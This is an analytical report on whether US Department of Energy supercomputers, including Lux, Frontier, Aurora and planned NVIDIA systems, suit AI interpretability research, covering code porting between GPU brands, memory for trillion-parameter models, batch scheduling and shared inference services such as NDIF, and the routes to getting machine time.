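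More heavily tuned kernels are harder to port. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may convert and compile without errors but still give wrong answers. Kernels that use NVIDIA's instructions for its matrix units need rewriting by hand.

In the attention step of each layer, a language model calculates how much every token should draw on each earlier token. The resulting table of weights can be very large. FlashAttention, a widely used set of kernels, avoids storing the whole table by working through it in small blocks. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.06*, a ready-made software package, includes FlashAttention and a similar library called FlashInfer.

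AMD has its own attention kernels, but their speed varies between releases. In ROCm 10.0.0, AMD's software picked a slow kernel for computing attention gradients. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026), this cut training speed by 9–25% for several models on the MI350X, which is similar to the MI355X in Lux. AMD fixed the problem in October 2026. Some other training jobs still took 6–22% longer than expected, including certain setups for GPT-2, a small model popular in interpretability research.

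A slowdown of that size is annoying but wouldn't stop a project, and it affects training more than the many short runs of a typical patching experiment. Fast attention kernels are also less useful to interpretability researchers than to most other users. FlashAttention never stores the table of attention weights, so a researcher who wants to read the table has to switch it off on any brand of GPU.

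Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, but not all quantised formats are portable between GPUs. The vLLM project announced support for Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, on the day of its release. Its example runs on four NVIDIA GB200 GPUs and loads weights in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. AMD's MI355X has circuits for a different 4-bit format, MXFP4, which scales the numbers differently.

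A researcher on Lux could use a 16-bit version, if the developer publishes one, or convert the NVFP4 weights. But conversion can change the weights slightly, in which case the researcher would be studying a slightly different model.

Inkling has several unusual components, including a new kind of attention, and each needs its own fast code. Developers tend to write that code first for the GPUs that most of their users have. This is usually why AMD users have to wait for a new model, though the Inkling announcement doesn't show that they had to wait for Inkling. AI tools may shorten such delays. Larson was building one in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafts the code that connects a new model to TransformerLens.

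AMD's support for its older chips is a bigger problem for Frontier. The October release supports vLLM on the MI300 and MI350 families but does not list Frontier's MI250X. AMD's *vLLM inference* (2026), the guide to a ready-made package, doesn't list it either. vLLM's installation guide does include the chip's family, so Frontier users can probably compile the program themselves, though with less help if something goes wrong. They can also use Hugging Face's slower library, which runs on PyTorch, because AMD does not limit PyTorch support to the newer chips.

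**Communication between GPUs.** GPUs that share a model add their partial results together at each layer, in a step called an all-reduce. AMD warns in its October notes that an all-reduce can give incorrect results on MI350-series GPUs, the family in Lux, when the communication library uses its "Low Latency" method. That method is meant for small messages, such as the roughly 16 kilobytes that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produces for one token in each all-reduce.

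This is the most worrying known problem for interpretability research, because researchers could mistake a wrong number inside a model for a discovery, whereas a crash would only delay them briefly. A one-line setting avoids the error by turning the method off, and Oak Ridge may already use it or run a different ROCm release. Researchers could also check for the error by comparing a smaller model's results on one GPU and on several.

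vLLM is also known to sometimes fail to restart after running a large model across eight GPUs, because the old process has not yet released its memory. Users can fix this by waiting or by stopping the leftover process manually.

These bug reports don't show that AMD's software has more faults than NVIDIA's, because AMD lists its known problems openly and NVIDIA's software has bugs too. A fair comparison would run the same interpretability code on both brands and count the failures, but nobody seems to have published one. The reports do show what problems to expect, most of which affect speed or have a simple workaround. Few affect experiments that run a mid-sized model on one GPU.

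Aurora is the only machine discussed here with Intel GPUs, whose software differs more from NVIDIA's than AMD's does. PyTorch supports them under the name `xpu`, so `device="cuda"` fails and researchers have to change it wherever it appears. vLLM describes its Intel support as basic, but the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) provides a working installation. ALCF's *Inference with vLLM on Aurora* gives instructions for running Llama-3.1-405B on two nodes, and the centre keeps copies of popular open-weight models on the machine. The installed vLLM version is 0.15.0, while AMD's October release supports 0.29.0, so some recent models may not run. ALCF supplies a script for a known error that occurs when a model runs for the first time. All of ALCF's examples use "eager" mode, which starts each operation separately instead of replaying a recorded sequence. This is slower, but interpretability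 code often needs it because a recorded sequence skips any Python code that reads or changes activations. Aurora is usable for this research, but harder to use than an AMD machine.

### How much work NVIDIA machines would save

NVIDIA machines save porting work, but how much depends on the project. Moving an experiment in plain PyTorch to Lux might take a day, mostly to install software and check that the results match. A project with a simple kernel like the one for lenses might need a few days, and one built on heavily tuned NVIDIA kernels might need weeks. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the saving is small for most interpretability researchers and large for a few. vLLM's *vime + ROCm* (2026) reports that both vLLM and PyTorch run natively on ROCm, which supports the optimistic view, though the post promotes AMD GPUs.

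Moving between NVIDIA machines takes some work too. FlashAttention-3, written for Hopper GPUs, uses instructions that Blackwell GPUs lack. Doudna's Vera processors use the Arm design, whereas Perlmutter's use x86, the design in most PCs and servers. nnsight's ready-made Linux builds are for x86 only, so on Doudna the installer would have to compile the library from source. This normally takes a few minutes, but a project can depend on dozens of such packages.

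Porting was probably not the main thing keeping interpretability researchers off the department's machines, since the department has already operated machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Equinox, Solstice and Doudna are therefore unlikely to make a big difference simply because NVIDIA makes their GPUs.

### Perlmutter and Polaris as a test

Perlmutter opened in 2021 and Polaris in 2022. Together they have about 9,400 NVIDIA A100s, and both run ordinary CUDA code. If porting code had been the main obstacle, we would expect interpretability researchers to have used these machines heavily for years.

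There is some evidence that interpretability researchers have used Argonne's machines. Pettyjohn and colleagues thank ALCF for computing time. They do not name the machine in their acknowledgements, but they used nodes with four 40 GB A100s, which matches Polaris. They trained lenses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 GPUs and for a 70-billion-parameter one on 96, 24 times what a typical academic has. They also ran eight training steps on Llama-3.1-405B, which was enough to show that the method works at that size but not to produce finished lenses.

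With the extra computing, the team put lenses on six types of location in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. They found that the places where toxicity was easiest to detect tended not to be the best places to reduce it (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.43). Earlier lens studies had looked for toxic language mainly in attention heads, one type of component. A researcher who looked only there would have missed the most effective targets.

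*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also credits ALCF. Three of the six people behind the lens study have positions at Argonne, and everyone behind the attribution paper had funding under the contract through which the department runs the laboratory. So the clearest users of these machines already knew the laboratory well. Software compatibility would have helped outsiders just as much, which suggests that something else explains why these users were insiders.

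Other interpretability researchers got their computing elsewhere:

- *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) used Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that researchers can reach through a programme of the National Science Foundation.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used resources from George Mason University's research computing office.
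- *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) thanks Yale's computing centre, a shared centre in Massachusetts and the cloud company Voltage Park.

Delta is the most interesting of these because it is also a public supercomputer, and most of its GPUs are from NVIDIA. Its use suggests that at least some interpretability researchers are willing to apply for time on a shared machine and wait in its queue.

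A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none on interpretability that credits Perlmutter or Frontier. This is weak evidence, because many papers don't say what hardware they used and a longer search might well find some that credit these machines. *Probabilistic Attribution* credits the whole Argonne facility, so its computing could have come from Polaris, Aurora or a smaller system. The most useful comparison would be between Perlmutter, which has NVIDIA GPUs, and Frontier, which does not. Many papers from Perlmutter and none from Frontier would have pointed to porting as a serious obstacle. With no papers from either, the comparison can't show much, though it gives no support to the idea that NVIDIA GPUs are enough to attract this research.

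The age of the GPUs also complicates the test, because their limited memory may have kept some researchers away. A Polaris node has 160 GB of GPU memory, as do most of Perlmutter's GPU nodes. ALCF advises that models of about 70 billion parameters usually fit on one Polaris node in a 16-bit format, so larger ones generally have to be split between nodes. But most interpretability papers study much smaller models, which fit easily, so memory is unlikely to explain all of the low use.

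A lack of available GPUs doesn't seem to explain it either, at least at Argonne. On 5 December 2025, ALCF posted a notice headed "Polaris: Submit Jobs Now, Get Through the Queue Faster". That suggests Polaris had spare capacity at the time, although only people with an approved project could use it.

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues named two practical obstacles to research on large models: lack of access to the models' internals and lack of computing resources. They also mentioned complex engineering, but not the difficulty of leaving CUDA. This omission is only weak evidence that porting is a minor obstacle, because nearly all academic AI researchers work on NVIDIA GPUs, and those who have never tried to use Frontier have no reason to complain about porting their code to it.

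Porting was probably not the main obstacle at Perlmutter or Polaris, where little of it was needed. It could still be a serious obstacle at Frontier or Aurora for researchers who have already solved their other problems. A small group choosing between equal time on Lux and Equinox should normally choose Equinox, if only to avoid debugging a communication library it didn't write.

CUDA helps only at Argonne and NERSC, whose new NVIDIA machines were not known to be open to users in early December 2026. Oak Ridge's two new systems, Lux and Discovery, use AMD GPUs and require ROCm, and Lux is the only one of the new machines known to be running. Researchers who port their code to Lux should be able to reuse most of that work on Discovery.

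## Whether the machines' memory and operation suit the work

The largest open-weight model available in December 2026 fits in the memory of one Lux node, but not in that of a single Frontier, Aurora or Perlmutter node. Memory is therefore mostly not an obstacle for anyone who gets time on Lux. The way supercomputers operate is a harder problem, because many interpretability experiments take seconds, while users normally get whole nodes for hours at a time after waiting in a queue.

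### Fitting the largest models

The largest open-weight model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Model Architectures*, a catalogue of the models that the research firm SemiAnalysis tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Several others have about one trillion, including Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

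All of these are "mixture-of-experts" models. K3 has 896 small networks, called experts, in a typical layer, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion of the model's parameters, but the GPUs must hold every expert because the router may pick different ones for the next token. K3 does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters, but it needs 27 times as much memory in the same number format. A node's memory therefore matters more than its speed for studying such models.

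A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1,000 GB. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) gives K3's weight format as MXFP4, in which each group of 32 four-bit numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. That comes to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1,490 GB for the whole model. The real files are probably somewhat larger, since developers usually keep a few sensitive parts of a model in formats that use more bits.

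The table shows how many nodes the weights alone would need:

| Model and format | Weights | Frontier nodes (512 GB each) | Servers with eight Blackwell B200s (about 1,440 GB each) | Lux nodes (2,304 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, 16-bit | 810 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One trillion parameters, 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,490 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8-bit | 1,600 GB | 4 | 2 | 1 |
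| Kimi K3, 16-bit | 5,600 GB | 11 | 4 | 3 |

On Lux, a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits leaves 1,300 GB free, and K3 in its 4-bit format leaves about 800 GB. Activations need little of that. K3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number of layers at 93. In a 16-bit format, one token's activations across all layers take up 1.3 MB, so a 1,000-token text needs 1.3 GB. The model also needs working space and a cache of attention results for earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Methods that use gradients need still more memory, because the GPUs have to keep results from inside each layer until they are used to compute the gradients. Even so, 800 GB should be plenty for most experiments on texts of ordinary length.

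Frontier suits the work much less well. Two of its nodes could hold the trillion-parameter model with only 24 GB to spare, so an experiment would need at least three. Its GPUs also lack units for FP8 and FP4 arithmetic. Software can store the weights in a shorter format and expand each block to 16 bits just before using it, but a program without that feature would normally have to store everything in 16 bits, and K3 would then fill 11 nodes.

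NVIDIA has not announced which version of Blackwell Argonne's planned machines will use, and that determines whether one server could hold K3. A server with eight B200s could not, but one with eight B300s could, since it would have about 2,100 GB of GPU memory. The copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model page on Dell's site lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. If the machines use GB200 racks, each rack would have 72 GPUs joined by fast links, with about 13,400 GB of memory in total, so even the 16-bit version of K3 would fit in one rack. That would be an advantage over Lux for models too large for one Lux node.

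Most interpretability research uses models too small to fill a node. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 16 GB, or 0.7% of a Lux node's memory, and the smallest job that OLCF describes for paying partners is one whole node. A researcher with a small model would have to run many copies at once to make good use of the node, which suits running the model on thousands of sentences but not trying out an idea.

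### Storing activations or computing them again

Recording activations over a large body of text takes far more space than a single experiment does. At 2 bytes per number, the output of one K3 layer takes 14,336 bytes per token, or about 14 TB for a billion tokens. Recording all 93 layers would take about 1,330 TB. Recording the neurons inside the experts would take nearly eight times as much space as recording the layer outputs, because each token passes through 16 chosen experts and two shared ones, each with 3,072 neurons.

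A Lux node's own drives would be full after storing one layer's activations for about 1.7 billion tokens. The shared file system, Orion, could hold far more, but a single project would not normally get a large part of it.

Researchers can avoid most of this by training a sparse autoencoder while the model runs. The model reads a stream of text, and its activations at the chosen layer go into a buffer in memory. The training program takes a random batch from the buffer, adjusts the autoencoder, throws the batch away and tops up the buffer. The batches have to be random because neighbouring tokens often have similar activations, and a batch from one document would skew the autoencoder towards that document. A buffer of a million K3 tokens takes up only 14 GB.

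The drawback is that trying a different setting means running the model again, though that may not cost much. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, which comes to about 208 billion operations per token for K3. If a Lux node reached 20% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, it would process a billion tokens in about 14 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour this would cost roughly $350, about what cloud companies charge to store 14 TB for a month. Storing the activations therefore makes sense for a team that will use them several times in the next few weeks, while most others would do better to recompute them.

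A team can also keep a random sample. Keeping the activations for one in every hundred of a billion tokens takes 143 GB, which fits on a laptop. This is enough to study common features (the parts into which an autoencoder splits activations). But a feature active on one token in a million would appear only about ten times in the sample, and rare features may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

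### 100,000 GPUs or a few nodes

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few large sparse autoencoder projects with published figures for computing use. The team trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions. This took a little over 20% of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The team also saved about 22,500 TB of activations to disk, which was presumably worthwhile because it could train so many autoencoders on the same data.

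Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took about 6.3 × 10²². How long that would take on Lux depends on how efficiently the software uses the GPUs:

| Share of theoretical 16-bit speed | GPU-hours | Node-hours | Share of Lux's minimum purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23,000 | 2,900 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 70,000 | 8,750 | 5% |

The minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours would therefore be enough for 20 to 60 projects the size of Gemma Scope. Four nodes running continuously could finish a project that size in one to three months.

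Gemma 2 models are small, but a similar project on K3 need not take much more computation. Suppose a team trains one autoencoder with a million features for each of the 93 layers, on 8 billion tokens. Each autoencoder has about 14 billion parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training them all would take about 6.4 × 10²² operations, and running K3 would add 0.2 × 10²², which makes the total almost the same as Gemma Scope's. Having K3 label each feature from 2,000 tokens of examples would raise the total by a bit more than half. These figures assume that a million features per layer are enough, and nobody knows how many a model of this size needs. With ten million per layer, training would take about ten times as much computation and would still fit easily into the minimum purchase.

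At 30% efficiency, Solstice's 100,000 GPUs could do the computing for Gemma Scope in about 14 minutes. No interpretability team could devise enough good experiments by hand to keep such a machine busy for long. Most groups would benefit far more from steady use of a few nodes than from brief use of a huge machine.

Some questions need far more computing, because a researcher who wants to know how a mechanism forms, or how it depends on the training data, may have to train models as well as study them. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 NVIDIA GPUs for about two months, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, or four times Lux's minimum purchase. Researchers could answer many of these questions, though not all, with smaller models. AI agents that design and run experiments could also increase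 demand for computing, since they can try far more ideas than a person can. But neither case describes the typical academic group, which has four GPUs.

### Queued jobs and short experiments

A batch scheduler such as Slurm, the most common one on supercomputers, works through a queue of jobs. The user writes a script specifying how many nodes the job needs and for how long. When enough nodes are free, the scheduler assigns them to that job alone. When the job ends or runs out of time, the scheduler takes the nodes back and anything in their memory is lost.

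Batch scheduling works very well for a simulation that runs for 12 hours without supervision, and it also works for training a sparse autoencoder. An organiser of a session at SC25, the 2025 supercomputing conference, wrote that batch-scheduled clusters can support AI training fairly simply, but that running trained models brings new difficulties.

Loading a model can take much longer than running an interpretability experiment on it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a server with four NVIDIA H100s. Loading Llama-3.1-8B with nnsight took about 6 seconds, 18 times as long as patching a batch of 32 sentences, which took a third of a second. Loading time rose almost in proportion to model size.

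At the same loading speed, about 2.7 GB a second, K3 would take around nine minutes to load. A patching sweep over a 14-token text would then need 1,302 runs, one for each token at each layer. In one run, 14 tokens can use at most a quarter of the experts, or about 370 GB of weights, which a Lux node can read in 6 milliseconds. The whole sweep could in theory take 8 seconds, or about 80 seconds with software ten times slower. If the result suggests another test and the job has already ended, the researcher has to queue and load the model again.

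Researchers can work around this within a batch system. Many centres offer interactive sessions, in which the user holds a node for a few hours and types commands directly. The model stays loaded, but the node sits idle while the researcher reads the results. Someone who runs a one-second experiment every minute keeps the GPUs busy for less than 2% of the session, yet the whole session counts against the project's allocation. A researcher can also plan hundreds of tests in advance and submit them together. This uses the GPUs efficiently, but the researcher cannot use the result of one test to choose the next.

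The obvious solution is to keep one copy of the model loaded and let many people use it. If each person needs one second of computing a minute, dozens could share the same node. But the model would still occupy the node when nobody is using it, at night and at weekends.

### Argonne's inference service

Argonne already runs a shared service of this kind. Michael Papka, the director of its computing centre, says in Globus' copy of the launch announcement of 26 May 2026 that the service spares researchers from building their own infrastructure. Globus is a University of Chicago organisation whose software handles the service's logins and requests. An earlier version had been running for some time before the launch, and ALCF (2025) explained how it worked in a webinar in December 2025.

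The design comes from *FIRST* (2025), a paper on offering AI models as a service across supercomputing clusters. A user sends a request in the same format that OpenAI's commercial service uses. The system checks the user's identity and passes the request to the cluster. If the model is not running, the system submits an ordinary job to the batch scheduler, loads the model and starts vLLM. It then keeps the model in memory for the next request. The user never deals with the queue directly, but a request for an unloaded model may still wait in it.

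The service runs on Sophia, a cluster of NVIDIA A100 servers, and on Metis, which uses SambaNova chips. ALCF reserves ten nodes on Sophia. Five always hold popular models, while the other five rotate among the remaining models and unload one after two hours without use. A model that is not loaded takes 10 to 15 minutes to start, which fits the rough estimate for K3 above.

Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* reports a selection of about 35 models, with about ten loaded at a time. They include Llama-3.1 in three sizes up to 405 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Google's Gemma 4 and Argonne's own AuroraGPT. None has close to a trillion parameters. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would not fit on one of Sophia's nodes, because an A100 server has at most 640 GB of GPU memory.

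The service does not expose activations, so even the simple Llama experiment would be impossible on it. Sophia accepts four kinds of request: chat, text completion, embeddings and large batches. Metis accepts only chat. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. It comes from inside a model, but the user cannot choose the layer or the token, and cannot change any activations.

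This is a software choice that Argonne could change. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observed in 2024 that vLLM and similar programs gave users only a model's inputs and outputs, but plug-ins now provide more access. Users cannot install a plug-in themselves, because the centre's administrators control the configuration. The administrators would have to install it and stop one user's changes from affecting another user's answers.

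Even in its current form, the service could help with one step of interpretability research. After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers often ask a language model to label each feature based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. This step only requires sending text to the model and receiving text back. In ALCF's sample output, a batch of 100,000 requests took just under eight hours. At that rate, labelling a million features would take a little over three days.

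The hardware should improve. ALCF's *AI Inference* says Minerva and Tara, two of the planned NVIDIA systems, will expand the service, but gives no date. Newer GPUs would make larger models possible but would not give anyone access to the activations unless Argonne also changed the software.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service for reading and changing the internals of large models. Northeastern University runs it with a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA is the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that houses NDIF's GPUs.

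NDIF remotely runs experiments written with nnsight, the library in the Llama example. The researcher writes the same dozen lines of code and adds `remote=True`. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight turns the experiment into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points in the model where they apply. It sends this small file to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. The server runs the model, carries out the operations at those points and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

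Sending the experiment to the model avoids moving the activations over the internet. Downloading all of K3's activations for a 1,000-token text would take about 22 seconds at 60 MB a second, the speed of the team's test network, while a patching score is only a few bytes. The team compared NDIF with Petals, an older system that sends activations to the user's computer and back for each change. NDIF was significantly faster at patching, and the two were about equally fast for ordinary use without changes.

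NDIF was also faster than loading a model on a reserved server, for models with 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, the delay from sending the request outweighed the time saved. So researchers with small models are generally better off using their own GPUs, and NDIF helps more with models that are harder to run.

The difficult part is sharing a model safely among researchers. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, let researchers run any code inside the model, so each needed a separate copy. NDIF's graph permits a limited set of operations and applies each user's changes only to that user's run. A national laboratory would probably care about such limits because it has strict rules about what outsiders can run. But newer versions of nnsight run the researcher's code directly, so a laboratory would need to check how well the current server isolates its users.

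NDIF's *The Fabric* says the service is free, available now, and runs on NCSA's Delta supercomputer. The original plan was to use the newer DeltaAI, which NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still names. The available models include Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says other models can be loaded on request. Users can run some experiments in a browser without writing code.

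The two services differ most in what they let researchers see:

| | Argonne's inference service | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Using AI models in science | Studying the models themselves |
| Host machines | Sophia and Metis at Argonne | Delta at the University of Illinois |
| Software | vLLM and SambaNova's own system | nnsight and NDIF's server |
| Largest model listed | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-405B |
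| Read activations | No, apart from text embeddings | Yes |
| Change activations | No | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | Running; Minerva and Tara to be added | Running |

NDIF's weakness is its small size. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, a copy of its home page on another site, lists one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each. If that count is still right, the H200 node has 1,128 GB of GPU memory and the others have 192 GB each. The total is 2,280 GB, slightly less than the 2,304 GB in a single Lux node.

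K3 in its released format does not fit on NDIF's large node. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version from a group called QuantTrio, cuts the expert weights to 2.5 bits and fits on one eight-H200 server, but such coarse rounding could alter the mechanisms that a researcher wants to study. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would barely fit on the large node, with little room for activations or a second user. The node could not hold Llama-3.1-405B in 16 bits at the same time.

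### What Kubernetes on Lux could change

Lux supports both Slurm and Kubernetes, a system from the cloud industry that keeps services running. An administrator specifies which programs should be running and how many copies of each, and Kubernetes finds nodes for them and restarts any that crash. OLCF will adjust the split of nodes between the two systems according to demand. It also warns that full-machine jobs may get fewer than 4,000 GPUs because some nodes may be running persistent services, so it evidently expects Lux to host some.

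One of those services could be a copy of NDIF. The code is free for anyone to install, and most of it relies on PyTorch, so moving it to AMD GPUs should be manageable. One node running all year would use 8,760 node-hours, a quarter of one percent of Lux's annual total. That node could keep K3 loaded for every interpretability researcher with permission to use it, and would roughly double NDIF's current GPU memory.

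Kubernetes makes this easier but isn't necessary. Argonne keeps models loaded on Sophia by submitting jobs to a batch scheduler, and NDIF runs on a public supercomputer. Mainly, a centre has to agree to set nodes aside and maintain the service. It is unclear whether projects on Lux will be able to run their own services, or whether people outside those projects could connect to them.

Centres are still working out how to run AI services. Beltre, Ogden and Pedretti (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* that cloud-style tools for running these services were only starting to appear at supercomputing centres. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, reported from the November 2026 supercomputing conference that many centres had begun serving AI models to their users sooner than expected. But Lockwood wrote that much of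 the enthusiasm "lacked a clear direction" and found some of the centres' choices worrying. Lockwood works for the storage company VAST Data and chose most sessions in advance, so this is one informed observer's impression rather than a survey.

AI agents may force centres to decide sooner. Lockwood describes a Harvard study which found that agents ran file utilities 49 times as often as people did on a supercomputer's login nodes, where users prepare their jobs. An agent that runs interpretability experiments would probably issue commands just as often, and starting a new job and reloading a trillion-parameter model for each small test would waste an enormous amount of machine time. A model that stays loaded and accepts short requests would suit both agents and people.

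Such a service would still have to compete with other uses of the same nodes. Far more scientists want answers from a model than want to study its internals, and a text-only service such as Argonne's can provide those answers without the extra work of exposing activations. Centres have little reason to add access to activations unless interpretability researchers ask for it or bring a project that funds it.

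## Who can get machine time

The Department of Energy gives out most of its machine time through competitions, and interpretability researchers could enter nearly all of them. But the big open competitions cover only the older machines. Time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission and to paying partners. Nobody has published a way to apply for Equinox or Solstice.

| Route | Who may apply | Main test | Size | Timing | Machines |
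|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Researchers in any country | Impact, and need for a very large machine | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | 6½ months from deadline to start | Frontier, Aurora |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge | Universities, companies, government agencies | Merit and fit with the department's mission | Roughly 50,000 to 4 million node-hours | 5 months from deadline to start | Frontier, Aurora, Polaris, Perlmutter |
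| Director's discretionary time | Often teams preparing an INCITE proposal | The centre's own judgement | No standard size; usually small | Apply at any time | Frontier, Aurora |
| NERSC's own allocations | Mainly researchers with a link to the Office of Science | Fit with that office's programmes | Varies | One main round a year | Perlmutter; presumably Doudna |
| Genesis award | Teams answering a funding call | Fit with a Genesis challenge | No public figure | About 4 months from call to selection in the first round | Department machines, presumably including Lux |
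| Paid use | Public bodies and companies | No public criteria | At least 175,000 node-hours per six months | Start in any month | Lux |

### The open competitions

INCITE, short for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment, is the main way to get time on Frontier and Aurora. It allocates up to 60% of their time, and INCITE (2025) announced 75 projects for 2026. For the 2027 round, INCITE accepted proposals from 8 April to 15 June 2026. An international panel ranks the proposals by merit and potential impact, while staff at the two centres check that each team can use the machine well. A committee of managers picks the winners, who are due to be announced in November and start work in January. Someone who has an idea in July, just after the deadline, therefore waits about 18 months to start.

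INCITE awards are also too big for most interpretability work. The programme expects to grant 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per project and looks for research that could not run elsewhere. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large sparse autoencoder project, would take roughly 38,000 node-hours on Frontier if its software reached 30% of the machine's theoretical speed, and 114,000 at 10%. The smallest normal award would cover at least four such projects even at the lower speed. INCITE suggests that people try another programme if they need less than a fifth of the average award and have no strong case for a leadership machine.

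INCITE commits 10% of its allocatable time to an early-career track for researchers within ten years of their PhD who have never led an INCITE project. This track suits a young field such as interpretability. Winners also get support from the centre's technical staff, which would help a team move its code from NVIDIA GPUs to Frontier.

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is a better fit. ASCR, or Advanced Scientific Computing Research, is the Office of Science's computing programme. For the year from July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* offered 20 million node-hours on Frontier, 16 million on Aurora, 1 million on Polaris and 1.25 million on Perlmutter's GPU nodes. Applicants do not need the department's sponsorship. ALCC's stated aims include broadening the community that can use these machines, and interpretability researchers would be newcomers.

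The Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information* specifies a narrative of up to 15 pages, plus milestones, a management plan and a security questionnaire. Outside experts and the department's programme managers review each proposal. The last deadline was 26 January 2026, and decisions were due by 29 May. If the schedule repeats, the next deadline will be in late January 2027, though no call for 2027–28 seemed to be public in early December.

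ALCC supported 56 projects in 2025–26, according to ALCF. Those in ALCF's *2025 Award List* received between 50,000 and 4 million node-hours across the centres, so a request for as much compute as Gemma Scope used would not be unusual. The Department of Energy says ALCC provides no funding, so a team needs a separate grant to pay its staff. ALCC also takes back some unused hours on 1 November and 1 March. An interpretability team that spends its first months on small tests could therefore lose hours it needs for a large training run in the spring.

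Director's discretionary time is the quickest way to start, and researchers can apply for it at any time. INCITE and ALCC together take at most 90% of the leadership machines' time, which leaves the centres at least 10%. OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026) says researchers often use discretionary grants to measure their code's speed for an INCITE proposal. A few thousand node-hours, a trial run for a fusion simulation, could be enough for a whole activation patching project.

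NERSC runs its own yearly round, accepting proposals all year but allocating most of its resources before the year begins. The largest share goes to "mission science", where the Office of Science's programme managers have the most influence over who gets time, so an applicant with no link to their programmes starts at a disadvantage. NERSC's exploratory projects are a more natural entry point for an outsider. NERSC will presumably allocate time on Doudna in much the same way, although the exact rules may change.

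### Getting onto the new machines

None of these competitions covers Lux. The Department of Energy says Genesis award winners get access to the mission's Platform, including AI models, agent software and supercomputers at the laboratories and partner sites. It does not say how much time each project gets or on which machine. If the first year's 297 projects shared the Genesis half of Lux equally, each would have about 5,900 node-hours a year, roughly enough to train Gemma Scope once. The real shares will be very uneven, and the laboratories may use much of the time for the mission's own models.

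A newcomer would normally have to wait for another funding call or join a team that already has an award. Joining a team is probably easier, since most awards went to universities and many projects plan to build models that somebody will need to check.

Prospective partners email OLCF to buy time on Lux, and its staff explain how to apply. OLCF does not publish its criteria, but the minimum purchase, which probably costs at least $1.5 million, already rules out nearly every academic group.

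There is no published way to get time on Equinox or Solstice. The 2027 INCITE call and the 2026–27 ALCC call leave them out. Around the end of 2025, the ALCF user guides covered only Aurora, Polaris, Sophia, Crux and a testbed for specialised AI chips. INCITE's 2027 awards run on Frontier and Aurora, so Equinox will probably not enter that programme before 2028. ALCC could include Equinox from July 2027 if the machine is ready, but this is a guess based on the calendar. Argonne could also keep Equinox for the Genesis Mission, as Oak Ridge has done with the free half of Lux.

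### Vetting, foreign staff and secrecy

The White House order requires the department to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for anyone seeking to use the mission's resources. It also calls for uniform rules on cybersecurity and data access for outside collaborators, including compliance with export controls. It does not specify what a check involves, how long one takes or who would fail. In *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects later guidance to shape who is eligible and who gets computing resources. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the order refers to no new or existing regulations. Until the department publishes detailed rules, applicants can only prepare for the checks the laboratories already make.

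Lux has the same security level as Frontier, "DOE Moderate", the federal category for systems where a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm. Projects at this level may use export-controlled software and data. OLCF plans to add a stricter level that would also allow health records and data covered by the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules should not be an obstacle for researchers studying models that anyone can download.

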